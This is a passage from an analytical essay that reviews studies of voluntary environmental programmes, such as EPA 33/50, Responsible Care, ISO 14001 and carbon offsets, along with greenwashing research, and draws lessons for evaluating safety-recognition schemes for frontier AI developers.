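*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied the chemical industry and, after allowing for differences between joiners and other firms, found that joining led to a statistically significant decline in releases between 1991 and 1993. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) looked at 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline came from a trend independent of the program. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes the disagreement as one about time effects, meaning changes that would have happened in those years anyway. In the worked example, allowing for such changes reduced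 the estimate from 15 to 5 or less.

Later studies examined individual factories, since a company could join without all of its factories taking part. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster than others. The effect was weaker when Bi and Khanna measured participation by company, perhaps because this mixed participating and non-participating factories.

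Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the scheme, but only 126 of the factories had made their own commitment. Those 126 cut their releases by 46.3% between 1991 and 1995, and the others by 42.8%. Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect in two of their three main models and a reduction in the third. When they applied an estimation method like Bi and Khanna's to their own larger sample, participation was weakly associated with higher emissions.

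This result is weaker evidence about recognition than it first appears. The EPA gave public credit to the parent company even if just one factory took part, so both groups of factories belonged to companies already receiving it. Vidovic and Khanna chose this design because they wanted to study voluntary action without an incentive. If a company had cut pollution at all its factories to protect its new reputation, their comparison would have missed the effect.

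The result also depends on which companies are compared. Among the publicly traded firms in the sample, members cut releases by 42.4% and non-members by 43.6%. Among all the firms for which the EPA supplied data, the figures were 41.8% and 30.4%. Someone could therefore conclude from the raw numbers either that members did no better than non-members or that they did much better.

Selection into the 33/50 programme also seems to bias comparisons in both directions. Larger polluters were more likely to join, which would make members look bad in a simple comparison. But in Vidovic and Khanna's larger sample, factories that had already reduced their releases before 1991 were also more likely to join, which would make the programme look effective.

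### What an invitation can reveal

One way to avoid selection bias is to compare invited firms with uninvited ones, since firms do not choose whether they are invited. Economists call such an invitation an instrument. Suppose invitations raise the share of factories that join from 10% to 60%, and emissions then fall by 5 percentage points more at invited factories than elsewhere. If the invitation affects emissions only by persuading factories to join, the extra 50% that joined must account for the whole difference. Joining therefore cut their emissions by 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

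Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, used this method on about 20,000 factories. The EPA had invited companies in waves, and the instrument was whether a factory's parent company was among the first 600 invited. They estimated that joining reduced toxicity-weighted emissions by 66% from 1991 to 1995, compared with 25% using ordinary difference-in-differences on the same data. A third method, which allowed each year's emissions to depend on the previous year's, gave a much smaller reduction but failed a statistical test of its validity.

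The 66% deserves less weight than the 25%. Hoang and colleagues defended their instrument by saying that the EPA had picked the first 600 companies from a ranking in *Fortune* magazine, not for their emissions. Vidovic and Khanna, citing the EPA, say that these were the companies with the highest releases. A year later, in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, the same three researchers (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) agreed that the EPA chose firms by their emissions, and they added a control for this. If large polluters were going to make unusually large cuts anyway, the method would have counted those cuts as effects of the programme and magnified them, just as dividing by 0.5 doubles any difference between the two groups.

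Hoang and colleagues found that the reductions lasted after the EPA ended the programme in 1995. Their difference-in-differences estimates were 33% for 1996 to 2004 and 28% for 2005 to 2013. Members may have bought equipment and learned methods that they kept using. But a gap that persists for 18 years after the publicity stopped could also mean that members were a different kind of company from non-members all along. The estimated effect on chemicals outside the programme supports this second explanation, since it grew from 10% during the programme to 58% in the final period. Hoang and colleagues interpret that effect as a spillover, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

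McGuire and colleagues offer some evidence that, while the programme ran, participants became more likely both to prevent waste and to recycle, recover or treat it. Afterwards, only the second group of practices remained more common, with a shift towards treatment, the EPA's least preferred option. McGuire and colleagues also note that Bi and Khanna found no effect on emissions in the period immediately after the programme ended.

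The 33/50 programme probably caused some reduction, but much less than the EPA's totals implied. The evidence does not support a precise figure. A 2007 review in Resources of several voluntary programmes found that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking".

### Carbon credits put a price on the counterfactual

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project keeps out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. A credit offsets those emissions only if the project would not have gone ahead without the money, a condition called additionality. A credit that fails this condition can be worse than none if the buyer would otherwise have cut its own emissions.

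Suppose a forest owner predicts that people will clear 100 hectares a year without a protection project. With the project, they clear 60, so the owner sells credits for the other 40. But losses in similar unprotected forests nearby suggest that this one would have lost only 70. If so, the project saved 10 hectares, and three quarters of the credits are for forest it didn't save. The owner has a reason to make the original prediction as high as possible.

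Researchers can check such predictions with a method called synthetic control. They weight several unprotected areas so that together they match the project area's forest loss before the project began. Later losses in this artificial comparison area provide an estimate of what would have happened without the project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) applies the method to forest projects and cites earlier research that reported "systematic over-crediting" in California's forest programme. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem across crediting projects.

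AI safety schemes have a problem similar to the one with the forest owner's prediction, because only the developer knows how much testing it had planned before it applied for a certificate.

### Why AI developers are harder to study

Researchers who studied the 33/50 programme had data on thousands of factories and still disagreed. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and this alone limits what statistics can show. Suppose there are six developers and three, chosen at random, join a scheme. There are 20 possible groups of three. Even if all three members then improve more than all three non-members, there is a 1 in 20 chance of seeing this result if the scheme has no effect, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If one non-member improves more than just one of the members, the chance of a result at least that good rises to 1 in 10.

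The AI Safety Index covers nine developers. Suppose four of them joined a scheme, and only those four followed the practice it rewards. If membership had been assigned at random, this would be strong evidence that the scheme had an effect, because the probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 126. But developers decide for themselves whether to join, so the calculation's assumption of random assignment doesn't hold.

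Synthetic control does not solve the problem either. A researcher could compare Anthropic with a weighted average of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, with the weights chosen to match Anthropic's past behaviour. But these companies differ so much in size, products and ownership that a close match might be a coincidence.

Recognition schemes affect every developer, which makes it hard to find a comparison group. Most of the obvious candidates signed the Seoul commitments or receive grades in the AI Safety Index. Even a developer that belongs to no scheme hires from the same pool of researchers and reads about its rivals' grades. If it improves to keep up, members and non-members will look alike, and the scheme will seem to have had no effect.

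Other events around the same time could also change safety practice. The hacking incidents and the employees' open letter of summer 2026 came within a few months of a new edition of the index. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such events only if they affect every company equally, and these did not, since the hacking incidents involved particular companies' models. If a developer joins a scheme after a scandal and then improves, the scandal might explain both the decision to join and the improvement.

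The data on AI developers are also weaker. Vidovic and Khanna preferred the toxics figures because reporting was compulsory, and they cite research showing that firms disclosed greenhouse-gas reductions selectively when reporting was voluntary. Even the compulsory data had faults, since GAO found that companies changed how they estimated waste from year to year. AI developers supply most of the information about their own practice, so a scheme may affect their reports more than their behaviour.

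### Designs that could work

An organiser can make it much easier to tell whether a scheme worked by planning for that question before launch. The simplest way is to invite companies in stages, in random order, so that those still waiting form a comparison group that did not select itself. The EPA invited companies to 33/50 in five stages but started with the largest polluters, which is why researchers have had to argue about its first 600 invitations. When programmes start at different times in different places, researchers can sometimes use the differences in timing instead. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* does this for state and federal pollution-prevention programmes in the United States, although states do not choose their starting dates at random.

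Inviting companies to join a scheme in random order helps even when there are few of them. There are 1,680 ways to divide nine developers into three successive waves of three, so if practice improved at each company just after its own invitation, and not before, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The design would fail if companies acted early because they knew their turn was coming, or if later waves copied the first. It would suit awards and labels better than pledges, which often work because everyone signs together.

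A rater could also randomise within companies. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators, which makes 333 company-indicator pairs. The reviewers could grade every pair but publish only a random half of each company's grades, keeping the rest sealed for a year. If companies improved more on the published indicators than on the sealed ones, publicity would be the likely cause. A scandal or law that affected a whole company would not distort the comparison much, since it would affect both halves.

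One drawback of this design is that the public would have to wait for half of the grades. The 333 combinations are also much less informative than 333 separate companies, because one decision by a chief executive can change many indicators together. Companies might also shift effort from the sealed half to the published half. If published scores rose by 6 points and sealed scores fell by 2, the gap would be 8 points, although average practice had improved by only 2. Researchers would therefore have to report both changes as well as the gap.

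Pre-registration would help prevent evaluators from choosing a method because they like its result. Analyses of the same 33/50 data found reductions of 25%, 66% and a much smaller amount, depending on the method. Researchers who know the results can favour one method without meaning to, and an organiser with a scheme to promote has a stronger temptation. Before launch, the organiser should publish the main outcome, the comparison group and the method of analysis. It could also deposit some of the indicators with an independent body and reveal them afterwards, so that developers can't prepare only for the published outcomes.

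A company applying for a certificate could first deposit with the same body its testing schedule and safety budget for the coming year, along with supporting documents from before the scheme was announced. Comparing these with what the company later did would give some evidence of whether the scheme changed its behaviour, even for a single company. A company could still understate its plans, like the forest owner, so older internal documents would be more convincing than a new forecast.

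Audits of practices that companies have not disclosed and the scheme does not grade would be most useful. Edelman could test TRUSTe's claims because SiteAdvisor signed up to websites as an ordinary user would, without relying on the sites' descriptions of themselves. Evaluators could similarly test AI models through ordinary customer accounts. That would show how a released model behaves, but not whether its developer had ignored a warning before release or left its computing clusters poorly protected. To check those things, auditors need access to internal records and staff. They would need this access before a company joins the scheme, and also at companies that do not join, to avoid repeating the main gap in Edelman's study. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators is therefore more informative if its rivals make the same offer.

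For some questions, researchers could study AI products instead of the companies that make them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for individual AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use or what data it collects, and the certifier could revoke it. If thousands of businesses deployed such agents, researchers could offer certification to a random selection of those businesses and compare them with the rest. The comparison would show whether certificates make businesses deploy agents more carefully, but not whether a safety award would persuade one of the few frontier developers to delay a model.

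## Did voluntary environmental schemes reduce harm?

There is far more evidence about environmental schemes than about recognition for AI developers. Most of the benefits researchers have found are small. One of the best-known schemes, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care, seems not to have reduced its members' pollution, though it may have prevented accidents.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

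The Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry was losing the public's trust. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the Bhopal disaster had hurt the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with the disaster. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association wanted to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and, by doing so, the public's view of them.

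Every company in the association had to take part. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours, but set no targets for results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it decided how and by how much. King and Lenox note that a member could redesign a production process or just use less paper in its offices. The Seoul commitments on AI leave developers similar freedom, since each sets its own risk thresholds.

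Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. Antitrust law also restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

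Such a scheme could still work. Executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, and companies can learn methods from each other at the thousands of meetings the association holds. But a careless company could also join so that the scheme's name protects its reputation, without changing its practices.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities on data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace increased after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

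One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but at companies that had not joined it.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident of the weaker conclusion that membership did not speed up improvement.

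### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. In their raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members of Responsible Care and by 2.6% a year among non-members between 1990 and 2000.

But the members' plants were dirtier, emitting on average about three times as much per employee over the period. A dirty plant often has more cheap improvements left to make, and a few very dirty plants can change an average a lot. Members might therefore have improved faster even without the programme.

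To allow for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed instruments that, like the EPA's invitations to 33/50, could affect pollution only through membership. They found several because a firm joins as a whole, so all its plants become members regardless of their own circumstances.

Their example is Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the programme becomes cheaper for it to join, because it has to do this work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Pressure in New Jersey should not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. So if plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere, the programme is the likely reason.

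For each plant, the researchers therefore recorded how much of the pollution from the firm's other plants fell under strict federal technology standards, how dirty those plants' branches of the industry were, and what sort of neighbourhoods surrounded them. This doesn't work for firms with a single plant, so for the full sample they used the share of other plants in the same branch that were members, whether the firm had been a member the year before, and whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

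The last two are open to doubt. A firm that joined last year probably had the same reasons for staying in this year, and those reasons might also affect how much it pollutes. The instruments based on sister plants have a different weakness. If Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey that they used in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for a reason unconnected with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests gave no sign of such problems, and different combinations of instruments produced similar answers, but no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

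After these corrections, the members' apparent advantage was gone. The main estimates showed membership raising pollution per employee by 3% to 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the full sample, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any reduction was probably small. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for different periods, some estimates showed increases of 7% to 9%, though these were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. Average pollution per employee across all the plants was falling by about 6% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than a year of the decline. With a larger sample, the researchers later estimated the average increase at about 15%.

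An ordinary regression that accounted for each plant's size, industry and previous pollution, but not its reasons for joining, had linked membership to over 20% more pollution. Correcting for selection removed most of that difference. Firms that found pollution hard to reduce seem to have been keener to join, so the ordinary regression made members' performance look worse than it was, while the raw trend had made it look better.

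The programme's effect also seems to have depended on how dirty a plant was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that it significantly reduced pollution in about 1% of their yearly observations of member plants and significantly increased it in about a third. The reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to learn from other members. They suggest that owners of cleaner plants may have treated membership as a substitute for further effort.

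Like King and Lenox, they could not rule out that non-members had improved in response to the programme. They also studied only the code on pollution. Responsible Care was a response to an industrial accident, and managers may have given more attention to preventing another one than to reducing pollution.

### It may have prevented accidents

The same two researchers tested this in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), using 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The slides for their talk on the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show a higher raw accident rate for members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. After correcting for selection, the researchers estimated that membership prevented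 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

A reduction that large is hard to believe. The data included only 304 accidents, and the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The model's results are also impossible if taken literally. They imply that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year, but 6.7 of the kinds that the codes were most directly meant to prevent, even though the second group is part of the first.

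A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members had 1.59, so the programme would have cut the rate from 2.25, or by a little under 30%. This figure is more believable, but matching can only account for differences that the researchers could measure. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, and this is the best evidence in its favour.

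A programme might succeed with accidents and fail with pollution for several reasons. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company with fewer accidents has lower liability and insurance costs, but may gain nothing from reducing unregulated pollution. Preventing accidents can also be fairly cheap, while reducing pollution usually requires new equipment. Much of accident prevention depends on the attention of senior managers, and Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly report and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers also have an obvious interest in helping to prevent accidents.

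If the same holds for AI, recognition should do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model's weights, than harms that fall mainly on other people.

The programme also seems to have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to limit the harm that an accident at one chemical company did to the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. Companies could benefit in this way even if they polluted as much as before.

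### Adding outside auditors made little difference

Many people blamed the programme's weakness on its lack of independent checks. Other schemes, including the Forest Stewardship Council's timber label, already relied on such checks. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that it would require them too.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe the change. By 2002 the law covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer did much to distinguish a company. Under the new rules, accredited auditors would visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants. The audits began in 2005, and all members had to complete them by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

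The same scheme operated first without third-party verification and then with it, which gives a rare opportunity to study the effect of verification on its own. The final version of the study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants. It found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents.

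The 2013 draft shows how the choice of scale can affect such a result. In a simple comparison, the emissions gap between the average member's plant and the average non-member's narrowed by about 58,000 pounds after 2005, a statistically significant change. But the two groups' emissions fell by similar percentages. Members cut more pounds because their emissions were higher to begin with.

The draft also found some signs of an effect in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because audits take several years to change how a plant operates. However, those years followed a deep recession, which could have reduced output more at members' plants than elsewhere.

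One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. They confirmed that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting failures, but the programme set no emissions limit for them to enforce, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if auditors checked emissions directly.

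The trade association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists improvements among members since 2017, including a 14% fall in greenhouse gas intensity and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants. It gives no figures for non-members, so, like the totals the EPA published for 33/50, these numbers don't show how much of the improvement the programme caused.

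### ISO 14001 has a better record

The association modelled its certificates on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To get the certificate, a facility has to review its effects on the environment, write a plan for managing them, give named people responsibility and have a procedure for correcting problems. It can declare its own compliance, but the organisation strongly encourages an outside audit.

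Potoski and Prakash argue in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that the certificate is valuable because it costs something. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. An audit may also uncover violations that regulators could punish, and this risk is greater for a careless company than for a careful one, as Spence's theory of signalling requires.

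Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. The average facility was out of compliance with air pollution law about 11% of the time in 2000 and 2001. After correcting for selection, they estimated that certification reduced this by nearly 8 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

The correction uses each facility's earlier emissions as an instrument. It assumes that these emissions don't otherwise affect compliance, because American air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures instead of amounts. That is debatable, since a plant with high emissions may have more equipment to maintain and more rules to follow, and so more chances to break one. Some facilities may also have obtained their certificates late in the two years, in which case part of the good behaviour came before certification.

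*Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash's 2016 review of research on voluntary programmes, cites a later analysis by Potoski and Prakash that found certified facilities were out of compliance for only one week less than others. Even this smaller reduction is a better result than most studies of Responsible Care's effect on pollution have found.

In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 facilities and found that those with certificates cut their emissions more than those without. Their 2013 paper, *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared countries and found that a 1% increase in a country's certificates was associated with 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. If this relationship held for larger changes, a country that doubled its certificates would have about 4% less. The paper found no significant relationship with water pollution. Potoski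 and Prakash had predicted a weaker relationship there because water pollution is less visible, so companies, regulators and campaigners pay less attention to it. That would be another case of effort moving towards what outsiders notice. However, countries where certificates spread quickly may also differ from others in ways the study did not capture.

The benefits may be confined to the dirtiest sites. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied American manufacturers of transport equipment. Certification significantly reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most, and did not reduce the waste that companies sent elsewhere. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger saw a similar pattern in Responsible Care, where the dirtiest plants were the ones that improved.

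Critics of ISO 14001 object that it certifies a management system and not its results, and Potoski and Prakash accept that description. A facility can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved, and a company with a poor record can get one if it pays for the system. A buyer who sees the certificate knows that the factory has a procedure for reducing pollution, but not how much it pollutes. ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI, also certifies a management system, so a developer could be certified and still release a dangerous model.

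A management system can still improve results when the problem is ignorance or disorganisation. Factories often break environmental rules because nobody has noticed a requirement or a faulty filter, and an annual search will find some of these problems. A system is less likely to help when a company knows how to reduce the harm but does not want to pay for it. This could explain why ISO 14001 has a clearer effect on legal compliance than Responsible Care's similar audits had on emissions.

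Mexico's Clean Industry Program concentrated on compliance from the start. A factory hired an outside auditor to find its violations, agreed a plan with the government to correct them, and received a certificate that exempted it from inspection for two years. Coglianese and Nash report that the program attracted larger, dirtier plants that had recently been fined. After the two years, members were as likely to be fined as non-members. Since members had started with worse records, this might be a real improvement. But an unusually bad year might simply have prompted them to join, and their records then returned to normal.

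### Early and late joiners

An average across all members of a scheme can hide a difference between early and late joiners. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy's Climate Challenge programme invited electric utilities to promise cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Coglianese and Nash report that studies found no difference between the reductions of participants and non-participants. But they also cite Delmas and Montes-Sancho, who found some evidence that late joiners were free-riding on the efforts of early ones.

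A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose utilities outside the programme cut emissions by 3%, early joiners by 6% and late joiners not at all. If the two groups of joiners are equally large, members cut emissions by 3% on average, the same as non-members. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss that early joiners did better than non-members and late joiners did worse.

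Companies have different reasons to join at different stages. A new scheme has no reputation to share, so its first members have to earn one, and they may need to show legislators real progress if they hope to avoid a new law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical model in which a core of firms keeps reducing pollution, even though others free-ride, because stricter regulation would cost them more. Once the scheme has a good name, a company can benefit from it just by signing, and TRUSTe's privacy seal seems to have declined in this way.

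Early joiners might have cut their emissions without the programme, so their better record does not prove that the programme affected them. The order in which companies join does not always matter, either. King and Lenox found little evidence that companies joining Responsible Care after 1990 differed from the original members.

This pattern is a reason to be careful with pledges that gain signatories over time, as the Seoul commitments did. A developer that signs later gets much the same credit as the first sixteen companies, but may not have done as much.

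### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Reviewers of the whole literature have reached noticeably different conclusions. Coglianese and Nash, who are among the more sceptical, conclude that studies which find any effect generally find a small one, and that voluntary programmes can at most modestly supplement regulation. The 2007 review in Resources found effects of between zero and 28% in its case studies. The highest figure came from 33/50, whose results are disputed. Energy and climate programmes had effects of less than 10%, typically about 5%.

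One of those cases shows why the counterfactual matters. In 1995, German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. It had kept most of its commitments by 2000, five years early. But the cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to check, had promised to do roughly what it was already doing. Its fuel efficiency improved at about the same rate under the promise as it had over the previous two decades.

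Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate studies, have been more positive. Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020) combined 53 studies of 182,926 companies in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*. EMAS is the European Union's own environmental management scheme. They found that certification improved environmental performance, and that the effect was stronger for companies that had held their certificates longer.

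In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and compared the programmes' governance, meaning how rigorous their internal rules and procedures were. Better-governed programmes saw larger improvements in their members' environmental and financial performance.

The findings differ partly because the researchers studied different programmes. Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues studied two certificates that normally involve outside audits. Coglianese and Nash concentrated on government programmes, many of which were easy to join and required little of companies afterwards. Both could be right about the schemes they examined.

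The studies also measure environmental performance in different ways, such as pounds of a toxic chemical, months of legal compliance or a manager's answers to a questionnaire. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues criticise some of the early research on ISO 14001 for relying on surveys. One questionnaire went only to certified companies, so it had no comparison group. In other studies, the people who rated the certificate's effects were probably the ones who had decided to get it.

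Combining studies does not remove a bias they share, even if the total sample is very large. Suppose a certificate reduces emissions by 1%, but the companies seeking it would have cut theirs by 4% more than other companies anyway. A study that does not account for this difference will find an effect of about 5%. The average of fifty such studies will also be about 5%, with a much narrower margin of error. Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find an effect, which would push the average up further.

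The finding about older certificates is ambiguous for a related reason. Companies may get better at using a management system with practice, but those that gain little from it may also let their certificates lapse, leaving the more successful ones as the long-standing holders.

Flankova and colleagues conclude that rigorous governance makes schemes effective. This is the most useful conclusion for anyone designing a scheme, but also the hardest to reconcile with the evidence from Responsible Care, where compulsory outside audits did not measurably reduce members' emissions after 2005. Audits are only one part of good governance, and they may achieve little when the standard contains no required result. It may also be that strict schemes attract better companies. Flankova and colleagues compared different programmes with different members, whereas the studies of Responsible Care followed one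 programme through a change in its rules. The second approach is better at isolating the effect of a rule, but it covers only one rule in one industry.

Both findings fit a cautious version of the claim, that strict governance is necessary for a large effect but does not guarantee one. None of the weakly governed schemes described here has clearly reduced harm by a large amount. Responsible Care's effect on accidents is a possible exception, but companies had their own reasons to reduce accidents.

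Strict entry requirements also limit membership. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which governments attach demanding requirements to the programmes with the best rewards, so those programmes attract the fewest members. The EPA's Performance Track offered public recognition and lighter regulation to facilities that made several commitments beyond what the law required. At its peak it had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have applied. Even so, the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

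A scheme's total effect depends on how many firms join and how much each one improves. If all factories start with the same emissions, a strict scheme that cuts emissions by 10% at 1% of factories reduces the total by 0.1%, while a lax scheme that cuts them by 1% at half of factories reduces it by 0.5%. The most severe AI risks may not add up this way. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe, much of the danger would remain even if a scheme made every other developer safer.

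## How do labels mislead, and what happens when they multiply?

A lax scheme may do little good, and it can do harm if buyers mistake its label for a strict one. They may pay more for a product that is no better than the rest, or overlook a better one. This can happen even when every statement behind the label is true.

### Telling part of the truth

A company can greenwash using only true statements. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is.

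One of their examples comes from a campaign report on the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. Only 3 of its 26 ships had the equipment. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry, so the company was also taking credit for a step it took under legal pressure.

American electricity companies similarly presented partial results as if they covered the whole company. A voluntary government programme let them report greenhouse gas reductions either for the whole company or for single projects. Lyon and Maxwell cite research showing that participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. Emissions from companies outside the programme fell over the same period. Anyone who used the reports to find companies that were cutting emissions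 would have picked the wrong group.

A vague claim such as "eco-friendly" misleads in another way, because it has no definite meaning for an outsider to check. In 2007 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, studied the claims on 1,018 products in large North American shops and concluded that all but one of the products made claims that were false or risked misleading people. The most common fault, found in 57% of the products, was to call something green because of one feature, such as the recycled content of paper, while ignoring others, such as the energy used to make it. Because almost every product failed, the test does not separate serious deception from loose wording. The study therefore shows that careless claims were common, but not how much damage they did.

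Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured how selectively companies disclose their environmental damage. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel explains the method with a railway company that causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them. Those 22 make up 81% of the relevant indicators, which makes the company look open, but they account for only 51% of the environmental damage it does. The company's score for selective disclosure is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

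The draft applied this measure to 4,750 large companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The average score was slightly below zero, meaning companies were slightly more open about their larger harms than their smaller ones. The most damaging companies were the least selective about what they disclosed, especially in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, since a notorious polluter can expect someone to check its claims.

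### Punishing greenwash can silence careful firms

Lyon and Maxwell use a mathematical model to work out how companies respond when campaigners punish selective disclosure. In the model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly for the environment. The managers do not always learn the result. If the company is silent about an activity, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding a failure or does not know the result.

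The numbers in this example are invented. A success adds 1 to the company's market value and a failure adds 0. Managers have a 50% chance of learning how each activity turned out. Outsiders think each activity has a 90% chance of success at a trusted company and a 10% chance at a distrusted one. If companies reveal only successes, an activity goes unmentioned either because it succeeded without the managers finding out or because it failed. For the trusted company, the chances of these are 45% and 10%, so outsiders still think an unmentioned activity has an 82% chance (45 ÷ 55) of having succeeded. For the distrusted company, they think the chance is only 5%.

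Both companies now learn that one activity succeeded and the other failed. Campaigners investigate any company that reports only good news, and this lowers the value of a company hiding a failure by 0.2 on average. The table shows each company's value after each choice.

| What the company reveals | Trusted company | Distrusted company |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success | 1.82 − 0.20 = 1.62 | 1.05 − 0.20 = 0.85 |
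| Nothing | 1.64 | 0.11 |

Without campaigners, both companies would reveal only the success. With them, the distrusted company does best by revealing everything, and the trusted company does best by saying nothing. The example keeps outsiders' beliefs fixed. In Lyon and Maxwell's full model those beliefs adjust, but more pressure still makes companies with poor expected performance disclose more and deters those with good expected performance from disclosing.

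If this applies to AI, campaigners who attack every incomplete safety report may get more information from developers with bad reputations and less from those with good ones. A rater can reduce the problem by also marking companies down for silence, as the AI Safety Index may do when a company does not answer its questions.

Lyon and Maxwell also find that an environmental management system discourages companies with poor expected performance from greenwashing. A company with such a system should know its own results, so outsiders treat its silence as bad news. If managers in the example had a 95% chance of learning each result, outsiders would put the chance that an unmentioned activity at the distrusted company had succeeded at less than 1%. This is a possible benefit of management certificates that studies of emissions would not measure.

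### Fifteen invented products get a real label

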